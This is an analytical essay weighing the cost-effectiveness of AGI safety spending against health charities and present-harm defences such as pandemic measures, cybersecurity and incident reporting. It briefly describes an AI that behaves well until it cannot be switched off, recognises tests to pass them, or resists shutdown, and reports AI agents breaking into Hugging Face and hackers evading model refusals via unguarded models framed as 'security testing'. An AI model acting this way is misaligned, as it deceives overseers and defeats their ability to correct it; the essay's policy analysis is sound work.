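The legitimacy argument does not apply to everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A donor choosing between safety research and mosquito nets restricts nobody's freedom, nor does a graduate choosing a career. Government research grants cost taxpayers money but do not forbid them anything. The argument is therefore much stronger against a ban on advanced AI than against the $10 billion of AI work that Shulman and Thornley propose.

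### The poor record of rough estimates

In 2013, Peter Hurford gave donors a different reason to be cautious, arguing that rough estimates of what a project will achieve have a bad record, even in fields where researchers can check the results. Hurford agreed that the far future matters most, but planned to keep giving to GiveWell's charities unless a donation elsewhere would teach people something about what works.

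One of Hurford's examples was an estimate that deworming treatment bought a year of healthy life for $3.41. GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheets behind it, and the corrected figure was $326.43, almost a hundred times as much. GiveWell had also once ranked VillageReach as its top charity, estimating that it saved a life for under $1,000, but after further investigation was unsure whether it had achieved anything. Hurford expected estimates for speculative projects to be worse, since the calculations are looser and nobody can compare them with results. If Lifland's figure of $375 per life for AI work were wrong by as much as the deworming estimate, the true cost would be about $36,000 per life, or eight times his figure for global health.

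Such errors would matter less if they were equally likely in both directions, but Hurford expected most of them to favour speculative projects. People tend to be optimistic about their plans and to overestimate how much they control. Saving the world is more exciting than handing out bed nets. People also forget how easily a plan with many steps can fail. A plan that needs ten independent steps to succeed, each with a 90% chance, has only a 35% chance of success.

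These examples give good reason to distrust a figure like $375, but they do not show that safety work is worse than bed nets, because a very good project can still be better after a large correction to its estimate.

### Pascal's mugging

Extremely small probabilities can also cause trouble. If we multiply the stakes by their probability, a tiny chance of something enormous can outweigh everything else we care about. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue of the same name.

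An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will do this. Pascal values the money in the wallet at one happy day, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. The offer is worth 100 days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet. If he had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have promised more days.

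Longtermist arguments can run into the same problem because the number of possible future people is so large. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger is in a pub and wants a drink, and he appeals to the minuscule chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future.

Balfour's mugger could not persuade someone who counts only people alive today, because at most 8.2 billion lives are at stake. A chance of less than 1 in 8.2 billion of saving them all is worth less than saving one life. If a donor can save a life through a health charity for $5,000, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of saving everyone is worth less than half a cent.

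Bostrom's mugger is harder to refuse because he offers the extra days to Pascal himself, not to future people. Someone who hopes superintelligence will let people live for an unlimited time has the same problem, since the promised benefit to each person can grow without limit even though the number of people cannot. To avoid it, they also need to limit how much the extra years count, for instance by discounting later years, as Bostrom does in some of his models.

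Once the stake has a limit, extremely small probabilities no longer matter, but fairly small ones still do. The donor breaks even on $1 billion of safety work if it cuts the probability of extinction by 1 in 41,000. This is well above the one-in-a-million threshold that Lewis suggests in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022). He thinks no one should dismiss a risk at or above that threshold as Pascalian, because sensible people guard against such risks all the time. For example, pilots regularly practise for engine failures, although fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of one.

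A single donation or career usually changes the risk by far less than one in a million. Lewis replies that almost any sensible precaution looks pointless if we divide it finely enough. He roughly estimates that crossing a British road once without looking carries an 8-in-a-million chance of serious injury. Someone who ignored all risks below 1 in 100,000 would therefore never look, and if they crossed once a day for 80 years, they would have about a 20% chance of serious injury.

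One reader of Lewis's post thought the real trouble with Pascalian probabilities is that people make them up. A voter in a huge election has a tiny chance of deciding the result, but well-understood models support it. A made-up probability could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis agreed that this matters. He would lower the estimate, drastically if necessary, and then act on the lower figure.

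Narayanan and Kapoor make the same objection as the reader, and it still applies when only people alive today are counted. They point out that even if only billions of lives are at stake, a 1% risk is serious enough to make drastic policies look justified, including stopping AI development. The case for those policies is unreliable if the 1% is a guess.

### Whether every decision implies a probability

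A common reply to the sceptics is that people who refuse to estimate the probabilities still have to choose. Suppose a foundation wants to save as many lives as possible and spends $1 billion on health charities instead of a safety programme. It is acting as if the programme would cut the risk of extinction by less than 1 in 41,000.

The philosopher Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with whatever rough judgements experts can give them. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100. Nobody had large statistical trials to settle the matter, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

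Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that numbers can show differences that the phrase "very unlikely" hides. People are very unlikely to reach Pluto by 2050 and very unlikely to reach the Andromeda galaxy, but the two probabilities are quite different. A probability also doesn't have to reflect a lot of knowledge. We would assign a 50% chance of heads to a fair coin, and also to a biased coin if we didn't know which side it favored.

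The AI researcher Joe Carlsmith defends his numbers in a similar way. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. He calls his estimates unstable and subjective, but thinks they make it easier to disagree productively than a phrase like "significant risk" would.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander, since they object only to using these forecasts in public policy. Other sceptics would not use probabilities at all. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends proposing several options, criticising them, and choosing whichever best survives the criticism. This is a reasonable way to choose between research proposals, but it is less useful for deciding whether to spend $100 million or $10 billion, because both budgets might survive.

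The sceptics are right that a decision reveals little about what someone believes. The foundation might think the programme would cut the risk by 1 in 50,000, or that it would achieve nothing. It might also have no opinion and prefer charities that can show results.

### Whether the risk only has to pass a low threshold

If even a small risk justifies action, we may not need to know exactly how large it is. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that society should spend something on preventing global catastrophes unless it can rule them out with extreme confidence, perhaps by putting their probability below one in a million.

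Chappell is unsure how to estimate the risk. Humanity's long survival suggests that it is low, while many AI experts fear that it is high. Someone who cannot tell which approach is right should give some weight to each. If you give 90% weight to the view that there is no danger and 10% to experts who put the risk at 10%, your overall estimate is 1%. Chappell also leans towards 1% for a global catastrophe this century and considers anything from 0.1% to 5% reasonable, but he admits that these are "basically made-up numbers".

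Price suggests an even lower limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could wipe out humanity. His crude upper limit is the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which is about one for every 10 million flights.

A low threshold can justify some spending, but perhaps not much. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would kill 8,200 people in expectation. A donor who could save a life for $5,000 through health charities should pay no more than $41 million to eliminate that risk. The US government, valuing each American life at $10 million, should pay no more than $3.3 billion. If the risk is 1%, far more spending could be worthwhile. A $1 billion programme would then save more lives per dollar than the health charities if it removed just 1/400 of the risk.

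Someone still has to judge whether the programme would achieve that. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought this would be especially hard for AI. For climate change, researchers can at least describe a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI development without any safety work is hard to describe, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to sell them.

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, Chappell applies the threshold argument to AI. He thinks urgent research and precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, we will develop a technology we cannot be confident of surviving. One commenter thought 1% was far too high, arguing that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any particular decade and that current language models cannot work out which skills they lack and learn them efficiently.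 The commenter also pointed out that Ada Lovelace warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's proposed computer could do, and that it took another century to build a general-purpose digital computer.

Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely in a decade when AI has already made surprising progress than in one picked at random. He added that even Lovelace should have allowed a small chance of rapid progress. His argument is stronger, because the commenter would have to be almost certain about what AGI requires to put the probability well below 1%, and experts disagree about that.

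Another commenter objected that nobody could show such a forecast to be wrong. If AGI has not arrived in ten years, people who gave it a 2%, 20% or even 60% chance can all say that their figure was reasonable. This is true, but if AGI does arrive, a sceptic who gave it a 0.002% chance can also claim to have been unlucky.

The first commenter also objected that researchers cannot study the safety of a technology that does not exist yet. If so, the work could be a waste of money however high the risk is. Chappell said he did not know enough about safety research to answer.

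### Which choice is the cautious one

Price and Chappell both think that uncertainty about such a large danger is itself a reason for caution. Price argues that wrongly dismissing the danger could lead to eight billion deaths, so people who want to set it aside should have to meet a very high standard of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor instead put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. These positions are compatible if Price's rule applies to whether to keep investigating a danger and theirs applies to whether to restrict people's freedom because of it. A government could then fund safety research now and wait for better evidence before banning anything.

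Slowing AI down may not be the cautious choice for people alive today, given the deaths Bostrom expects during a delay. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could be confident of this when they consider forecasts so unreliable. Uncertainty is a better argument for research that does not delay AI than for slowing AI down, since the main danger of such research is wasting money.

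### A range instead of one number

People who distrust a single figure can give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes such ranges as "interval probabilities", which philosophers usually call imprecise probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of an event between 25% and 50% thinks it is at least as likely as two heads in a row and at most as likely as heads on one toss.

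Suppose a donor can say only that a $1 billion safety programme would cut the risk of extinction by somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The programme would then save between 8,200 and 820,000 lives in expectation. Health charities would save 200,000 with the same money. Because that figure falls within the programme's range, the donor cannot tell which option would save more lives in expectation.

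Taking the middle of the range does not settle the choice, because there is more than one way to calculate it. The average of the two figures is about 1 in 20,000. At that probability, the programme would save an expected 414,000 lives and be the better choice. But 1 in 100,000 is also in the middle, since it is ten times the lowest figure and a tenth of the highest. The programme would then save only 82,000 expected lives, and the charities would be the better choice. A donor who judged the programme by the bottom of the range would also choose the charities. Some philosophers would say that either choice is reasonable.

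A government could still decide using the same range. Even a cut of 1 in a million would save 330 Americans in expectation, worth $3.3 billion at $10 million a life, so the programme would pass a cost-benefit test anywhere in the range. A sceptic would object that the range should go down to zero because nobody has shown that the programme would work, in which case the government's choice would be open too.

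A range also cannot account for possibilities nobody has thought of. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that this kind of uncertainty affects any estimate of the probability of AI doom.

When a range of probabilities leaves a choice open, one way to proceed is to look for other options that do well across the whole range. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends asking which measures would work under many plausible conditions, even if nobody can estimate the probability of extinction precisely. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense for a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader accepted this but asked whether the policies shouldn't also work well if the risk turns out to be high.

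## The case for work that pays off even if AGI does not arrive

Someone who distrusts every estimate of AGI risk can still support AGI-focused work that would help people alive today whether or not AGI arrives. Better defences against engineered viruses, for instance, might also stop natural ones. On this view, governments and donors should choose work that would be worth its cost even if AGI were never built.

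### Deleting AGI from the calculation

To find such work, we can delete the AGI scenario from the calculation and see what benefit remains. If p is the probability that AGI arrives, the expected benefit of a programme is

p × benefit with AGI + (1 − p) × benefit without AGI

Setting p, the probability that AGI arrives, to zero leaves only the work's benefit without AGI. The calculation still includes today's AI systems and the crimes people commit with them. If the remaining benefit exceeds the cost, people can support the programme without agreeing on p, as long as AGI's arrival would not make the work useless or harmful.

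The $1 billion programme in the earlier example cuts the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which is worth about $47 billion to the United States. If AGI never arrives, a programme that only makes AGI safer has no benefit, but one that also prevents $1.2 billion of hacking losses is still worth its cost.

Work that fails this test may still be easier to justify if it has some benefits unrelated to AGI. The $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley would spend on AI would break even by cutting the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. If the same work also brought $4 billion of benefits unrelated to AGI, the cut needed to break even would fall to about 0.0009 points.

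### Pandemic defence

Shulman and Thornley's main calculation depends on catastrophes that kill billions of people. In a footnote, they justify the pandemic measures without counting such catastrophes. They cite an October 2020 estimate that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year (0.002 × $16 trillion), slightly more than the measures' cost of about $30 billion a year.

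That is a narrow margin. To break even, the measures must cut the annual chance of a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 by about 0.19 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley put that chance at 1%, because such pandemics have happened about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent nearly a fifth of them. They think this is easily achievable, but they have no measurement of it. The once-a-century rate is also based on very few pandemics. If the true rate is one every 200 years, the measures would have to prevent nearly two-fifths.

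The $16 trillion estimate is probably too low, because it assumed 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed total had passed 1.2 million by 2025. At $7 million a life, the additional deaths add about $4 trillion to the cost, which lowers the break-even cut to 0.15 points.

This is a good argument for government spending, but not for donations meant to save as many lives as possible. A 0.2-point cut saves about 2,400 American lives a year in expectation, at $12.5 million each. Even if the pandemic would kill ten times as many people abroad and the measures protected them equally well, saving each life would cost over $1 million. The programme passes a cost-benefit test because it also prevents illness and economic losses, which a comparison of lives saved leaves out.

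### Defence against AI-assisted hacking

Hackers already use AI against people alive today. *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework*, an FBI warning issued in November 2026, describes free software that uses language models to carry out most stages of an attack. Criminals had been using ARTEX since at least August, and some went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. In South Korea, they stole about 67,000 people's personal information from financial institutions.

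The FBI also linked ARTEX to an attack on customers of a cloud backup service. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports that the attack involved attempted logins to more than 2,250 organisations' systems, not confirmed breaches.

Cyberattacks have also hit schools and emergency services. In September 2026, attackers encrypted 37 machines belonging to a group of British schools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics* (2026). The security company Bitdefender inferred that an AI system was writing some of the commands, because a complete rewrite arrived as quickly as a minor correction. Another company, Acronis, traced attacks in 11 countries to one person using 12 AI agents, as Cybernews reported in *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks*. The attacker obtained patients' heart readings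 and ambulance video from a system run by Taipei's fire department.

Bitdefender and Acronis sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to stress the danger. But government agencies have given similar warnings. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said that AI-assisted attackers had triggered unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

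The best available figures for the cost of cybercrime come from complaints to the FBI. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) puts total reported losses in 2025 at $20.9 billion. The FBI linked nearly $893 million of that to AI. A defence programme that cost $100 million a year would have to prevent about 11% of the AI-linked losses to pay for itself. If it worked equally well against all cybercrime, it would have to prevent only about 0.5% of total losses.

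Both calculations overstate how much network security could save, because most of the losses came from fraud. Many victims sent money to a fake investment scheme or to someone impersonating a person they trusted, and safer hospital computers would not have prevented that. Excluding fraud leaves about $3.2 billion in losses, of which the programme would have to prevent 3%. This still seems achievable, and the figures leave out unreported attacks and everything from 2026.

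### Testing and incident reporting

Companies and governments can cause harm by using AI systems they have not tested properly. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight Institute at Columbia University, gives the example of a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. Better testing would have been useful whether or not AGI ever arrives.

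Reporting rules help people learn from failures that testing misses. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers know very little about how criminals use AI. A public database of AI incidents relies on news stories, so it contains only the cases that journalists hear about and choose to cover.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report some incidents. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warns that serious cases could still go unreported unless regulators interpret the law according to its purpose. LawAI's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also cites a May incident involving RubyGems, which distributes software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

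These cases show that there are present harms to report, so better reporting is plausibly worthwhile even if AGI does not arrive. But nobody has estimated how many of these harms it would prevent, whereas there is an estimate for pandemic defence.

### Research on controlling superintelligence

Research on how to control a superintelligence keeps the least value if AGI never arrives. If nobody builds a system that can outwit its developers, a method for stopping it from resisting shutdown has no direct use. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that, when they wrote, AI systems that pursued unintended goals had done little harm because developers could switch them off or retrain them. It is harder to claim this about current systems since the Hugging Face attack, and research that would prevent a similar attack keeps some of its value even without AGI.

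Much safety research also improves the systems people use now. Narayanan and Kapoor say that alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend, has made chatbots less harmful and helped companies sell them. Alignment can also hinder criminals. In the attacks that Acronis investigated, commercial models helped the hacker build the system but repeatedly refused to find or exploit weaknesses, which pushed the hacker towards less capable models.

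A donor should be careful about counting these benefits, because companies earn money from reliable chatbots and would probably pay for much of this research themselves. They have less reason to fund the theoretical work, but that work is also the most likely to be worthless without AGI.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor have developed a broad policy programme based on the preference for present benefits. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and to remain under human control, but they want policies that make sense even if this forecast is wrong.

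They call their strategy "resilience". A resilient society prepares to limit the damage from accidents, attacks and sudden advances in AI without having to predict which will come. Narayanan and Kapoor describe most of their proposals as "no regret" policies, which would be useful whatever happens to AI:

- protecting a free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy
- funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts in government and making developers disclose more about their systems
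- building early warning systems, protecting whistleblowers and helping defenders use AI to find flaws in their own software

They would also encourage competition among AI companies, the open release of models, and several regulators instead of one. They admit that these policies might make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously. A benefit without AGI is not always enough to justify a policy, because open release, for example, could help people today and still turn out to be a terrible mistake if AGI arrives.

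Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up from May 2026, they argue that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions delay access only briefly. The case of ARTEX supports their argument, since copies and a commercial version remained available after its developer withdrew the software in October 2026.

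They would put most defences outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot detect whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but an email filter can block suspicious messages whoever wrote them. For biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. The refusals that Acronis recorded suggest that safeguards inside models can be more effective than this view implies. But the FBI found that ARTEX users mostly chose cheap Chinese models that had no visible safeguards when told the work was security testing, and refusals by other models will achieve little while attackers can use models like these.

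The programme is also hard to carry out because legislators, agencies, hospitals and schools would all have to act, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is one reason governments have invested so little in resilience. They lean towards improving ordinary policymaking, but their argument gives little reason to expect improvement soon.

### AlgorithmWatch's case from rights

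AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people, also wants more attention to present harms, but bases its argument on human rights. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the "sole focus". They think people who treat AGI as inevitable stop asking which AI systems society wants and who should build them.

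They call their alternative "rights-first, participatory, and evidence-led". AlgorithmWatch develops ways to assess how an AI system would affect people's rights before anyone uses it. It has also investigated the working conditions of people who train AI. Separately, it found that safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably recognise regional candidates in Germany.

Loi and colleagues object to the longtermist argument from huge numbers of future people, but one of their objections also applies when only people alive today count. They object that a cost-benefit analysis would let a large enough gain outweigh a violation of someone's rights. If an AI system unfairly denied 500 people a job interview, the harm might count for very little in a national calculation, but AlgorithmWatch would still want the government to stop the system.

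Loi and colleagues also suggest that protecting rights now could reduce long-term risks. If rights violations weaken democracy, governments may become less able to cooperate against threats to humanity's survival. They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI. They give no evidence for that comparison, but even a smaller effect would add to the case for work they already support on other grounds.

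### Whether this work would help against AGI

Defences against present harms might miss dangers that only AGI would create. An AI system might behave well until humans can no longer switch it off, and only then pursue its own goals, so there would be no incidents to report while people could still stop it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations test a system in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its developers would immediately shut it down and redesign it. This is a good answer to the fear of an AI that takes its instructions too literally, but it does not address an AI that recognises a test and behaves well to pass it.

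To guard against that danger, they would rely on engineers who can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. Nobody knows whether this would work on a system far more capable than the people examining it. Research to find out is among the work that would keep the least value if AGI does not arrive.

In a related objection, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are deeply wrong to think people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. But it says their policies may still be correct, because slowing down defenders while attackers use AI to get stronger would be dangerous.

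Supporters of work on present harms can also say that it builds institutions and skills that governments would need for AGI. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal that LawAI also publishes, argues for building that capacity now. It says that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, but that its abilities, benefits and risks are deeply uncertain. A government office that investigated today's AI incidents would train staff, learn what records to demand from companies and find gaps in its legal powers. Starting this work during an emergency would be much harder.

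This reply is strong where the problem is a slow or ignorant government, but weaker where the problem is technical. An experienced regulator could order a company to switch off a dangerous system, but couldn't tell it how to make the system safe if nobody had worked that out.

### The price of insisting on present benefits

The work that most benefits people today may not be the work that most reduces AGI risk. If the same project ranked first on both, that would be what Lewis calls a "suspicious convergence".

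Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on either network security or research on controlling superintelligence. The security programme would prevent $1.5 billion of hacking losses and, if AGI is coming, cut the risk of extinction by 1 in a million. The research would cut the risk by 1 in 20,000 if AGI is coming, but would do nothing if it isn't. At $10 million for each American life, the cut in risk is worth $3.3 billion for the security programme and $165 billion for the research.

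If the government is certain that AGI will not arrive, it should choose network security. But the research has the higher expected value if there is at least a 1% chance that AGI is coming and that the estimates of what each programme would achieve are right. At 10%, the research has an expected value of $16.5 billion, nine times that of the security programme. These figures are invented, and someone who doubts that the research would work can reasonably put the chance below 1%. Anyone who puts it much higher gives up a lot of expected value by insisting on benefits that do not depend on AGI.

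A government that funded only measures worth their cost without AGI could keep the roughly $300 billion of pandemic defence in Shulman and Thornley's programme, but might drop much of the research in the programme's $10 billion AI budget. Dropping all of that budget would save only about 3% of the itemised cost. Yet Ord thinks AGI is more than three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause an existential catastrophe this century.

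## How much the answer changes with the numbers put in

Someone willing to estimate the risk from AGI can still trust the result too much. Lifland's estimate that AI work saves a life for $375 looks exact, but he was unsure whether the "1%" he started from meant one percentage point or 1% of the risk. The other meaning would have given an answer of $37.50.

### Nine answers from one formula

The table shows how many lives a $1 billion safety programme would save in expectation, depending on the risk of an AI catastrophe and how much of that risk the programme removes, assuming that a catastrophe would kill everyone. Health charities that save a life for $5,000 would save 200,000 people with the same money, and figures above that are in bold.

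| Risk of extinction | Programme removes 0.01% of the risk | Programme removes 0.1% | Programme removes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 820 | 8,200 | 82,000 |
| 1% | 8,200 | 82,000 | **820,000** |
| 10% | 82,000 | **820,000** | **8,200,000** |

The programme's cost per life saved is $122 in the bottom right corner of the table and $1.2 million in the top left. The programme beats the health charities in three of the nine cases, but this doesn't mean it has a one-in-three chance of beating them, because the share depends on which cases the table includes. An extra row for a risk of 0.01%, for example, would lower the share without providing any evidence about AI.

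Published estimates disagree almost as widely as the table does, from about 820 lives in Jones's baseline model to 2.7 million on Lifland's assumptions.

Unlike the donor's decision, the government's is fairly robust to changes in these two inputs. At $10 million a life, the programme has to save only 100 Americans to justify its cost. About 4% of the world's people are American, so the programme meets that threshold in every case except the top left, where it saves only 33 Americans.

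### Multiplying uncertain guesses

In practice, people are unsure about several inputs at once. Suppose a donor estimates the programme's effect from three guesses:

- The risk of extinction is 1%.
- $1 billion buys 100 useful research results.
- Each result removes 0.001% of the risk.

Together, these remove 0.1% of a 1% risk, which saves 82,000 lives at $12,200 each. The health charities look more than twice as good.

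Suppose the donor is 90% confident that each of the three guesses is within a factor of ten of the truth, so that the risk, for example, is probably between 0.1% and 10%. If the errors are independent, they will often partly cancel, and the product will rarely be wrong by a factor of 1,000 (10 × 10 × 10). On a scale where each step means multiplying by ten, the 90% range for each guess extends one step either way. The range for the product extends √(1 + 1 + 1), or about 1.73 steps, which is a factor of about 54. The donor can then be 90% confident that the programme would save between 1,500 and 4.4 million lives.

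To calculate the average, the donor also has to choose the shape of the distribution. A common choice for quantities like these is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve. An estimate is then as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. In the discussion of *Making better estimates with scarce information*, a forum post about rough calculations, one reader gives the formula for its mean:

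mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, which measures how widely the values spread. It is 1.40 for each of the donor's guesses and 2.42 for their product, so the product's mean is about 19 times its median. The programme now saves 1.55 million lives in expectation, at about $650 each. It looks nearly eight times as good as the health charities, even though there is only a 36% chance that it would be better than those charities if the true inputs were used.

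A small number of very favourable cases produce this result. The best 1% of cases supply over half of the expected value, and the best 5% supply nearly four-fifths. The worse half supplies less than 1%. The donor's decision therefore depends on how likely high risk, productive researchers and powerful results are to occur together, which is probably the part the donor has thought about least. A few of these cases are impossible, because a lognormal distribution allows a risk above 100%, but capping the risk at 100% lowers the mean by only about 4%.

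Wider ranges also make the programme look better, even if the donor has learned nothing in its favour and has only become less sure of the guesses. If each guess were probably within a factor of three of the true value, the mean would be only twice the median, and the health charities would still look better. With a factor of 30, the mean would be about 600 times the median.

In *Lognormal Priorities* (2020), a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson fitted lognormal distributions to answers from opinion polls on how many people should work full-time on various problems. For the surprise arrival of very advanced AI, the median was 680 workers and the mean was 400,000. For the danger of an angry god whom humanity had neglected, the median was 0.04 of a worker and the mean was three million. Ranking the two problems by mean would therefore put the angry god first.

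Hanson concludes that society probably puts too much effort into problems where individual estimates are very noisy, and he advises people to prefer high medians to high averages. He makes an exception for variation that would remain even if everyone pooled what they knew. The exception matters because medians can also mislead. Most houses never catch fire, so the median benefit of a smoke alarm is zero, yet buying one is sensible. But we know how often houses burn down, whereas the extreme cases in the AI calculation come from a probability distribution whose shape the donor picked.

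### Lewis's two averages

Lewis's estimate of the cost of reducing extinction risk depends heavily on the method of averaging. His central figures give about $3,000 per life-year, but the mean across his ranges is $9,200.

When a project's benefits are uncertain, the right cost per life-year is the total cost divided by the expected number of life-years, not the average of the possible costs per life-year. Suppose $1,000 buys either one life-year or ten, with equal probability. The cost of a life-year is then either $1,000 or $100, which averages $550. But the donor can expect 5.5 life-years, or one for every $182. Someone who funded many such projects would pay about $182 per life-year. For the same reason, two readers of *Making better estimates with scarce information* prefer to calculate benefits per dollar instead of dollars per benefit.

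If Lewis's inputs are right, $3,000 per life-year is therefore a better guide than $9,200, though it may be slightly too low. Multiplying the inputs he lists gives 247,000 life-years for $1 billion, or about $4,000 each. His figure is 330,000, which presumably also reflects his ranges. He adds that choosing different distributions can change the mean by a factor of about two.

Lewis's conclusion still holds despite all this. A malaria charity that buys a life-year for about $70 is over 40 times as cost-effective as a project that buys one for $3,000. But the choice of average could change the ranking for someone more optimistic about the project. If the risk were ten times as high as Lewis assumed and the money removed ten times as large a share of it, the project's cost per life-year would fall to $92 under one average and $30 under the other. The malaria charity would be cheaper than the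 project in the first case and more than twice as expensive in the second.

### The risk at which Jones would spend nothing

Jones's rule for when a country should spend nothing on AI safety is

ξ × T × WTP < 1

In his baseline, a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk (ξ = 0.5), T is ten years, and eliminating all of that risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP (WTP) when the starting risk is 1%. WTP changes in proportion to the risk, so for a starting risk of δ₀ it is 60 × δ₀. The rule becomes

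0.5 × 10 × 60 × δ₀ < 1

The country should therefore spend nothing if the risk over the decade is below 1/300, or about a third of 1%.

That threshold is slightly too high because ξ × T is an approximation. The exact term in Jones's model is −T × ln(1 − ξ), which is 6.9 instead of 5 because the first dollars reduce the risk more than later ones. Using it lowers the threshold to 1/416, or about 0.24%.

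Just above the threshold, the best level of spending rises steeply. In this model, it is zero at a risk of 0.2% but 8.3% of GDP every year for a decade at a risk of 0.5%, and it would be hard to justify one of these risk estimates over the other. Jones notes how sensitive the answer is to the main inputs.

These thresholds are based on Jones's way of counting the costs, which compares ten years of spending with one year of lost consumption. Correcting this mismatch in units raises both thresholds tenfold, to about 3.3% and 2.4%, well above his baseline risk of 1%.

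In Jones's 10 million random runs, every starting risk from 0% to 2% was equally likely. Running the model that many times gives a precise average for that range, but it cannot show that the range is right. Jones calls the range relatively conservative and does not derive it from data.

*Choosing priors*, a set of statistics course notes, warns that treating every value as equally likely causes many problems, even though it may look like a neutral way to express ignorance. The notes trace the idea to an old rule called the principle of insufficient reason. One problem is that people can be ignorant about a risk in different ways. Someone who has no idea whether the danger is nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 might prefer to give each tenfold range the same probability. The table compares this with Jones's choice, using 0.002% as the lowest risk considered so that there are three tenfold ranges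 below 2%.

| What is equally likely | Average risk | Chance that the risk is below 0.24% |
|---|---|---|
| Every value from 0% to 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Every tenfold range from 0.002% to 2% | 0.29% | 69% |

Both rows could describe a person who thinks the risk is below 2% and knows little else about it. In Jones's original model, the risk is very likely to be high enough to justify spending under the first row, but probably not under the second.

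The upper limit also matters. When Jones raised it from 2% to 10%, the average best spending level more than doubled. Similar choices affect medical research, where there are data on individual patients. In a common method for estimating treatment costs, researchers set an upper limit on how much costs might vary between patients. Ling, Gabrio and Baio (2025) found that the choice of limit could greatly change the estimated costs, and potentially whether a treatment looked worth paying for.

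### Karnofsky's case for shrinking rough estimates

In the three-guess example, greater uncertainty made the programme look better, but Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, thinks uncertainty should usually make us more sceptical. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compares a restaurant that averages five stars from three reviews with one that averages 4.75 stars from 200. Most people would trust the second rating more. Three reviews are weak evidence of a restaurant's quality, so we should assume the first restaurant is closer to average than its rating.

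A beer-rating website that Karnofsky describes scores each beer as if it already had ten reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores only 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars scores 4.70.

Statisticians call what someone believes before seeing an estimate a "prior". Karnofsky argues that donors should combine every estimate of a charity's impact with a prior about how much good charities usually do. The rougher the estimate is, the closer the final answer should be to the prior. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow bell curves, the best combination is

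final estimate = (prior ÷ sₚ² + new estimate ÷ sₑ²) ÷ (1 ÷ sₚ² + 1 ÷ sₑ²)

Here sₚ is the standard deviation of the prior and sₑ is the standard error of the new estimate, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth. When values differ by large factors, the formula uses their logarithms.

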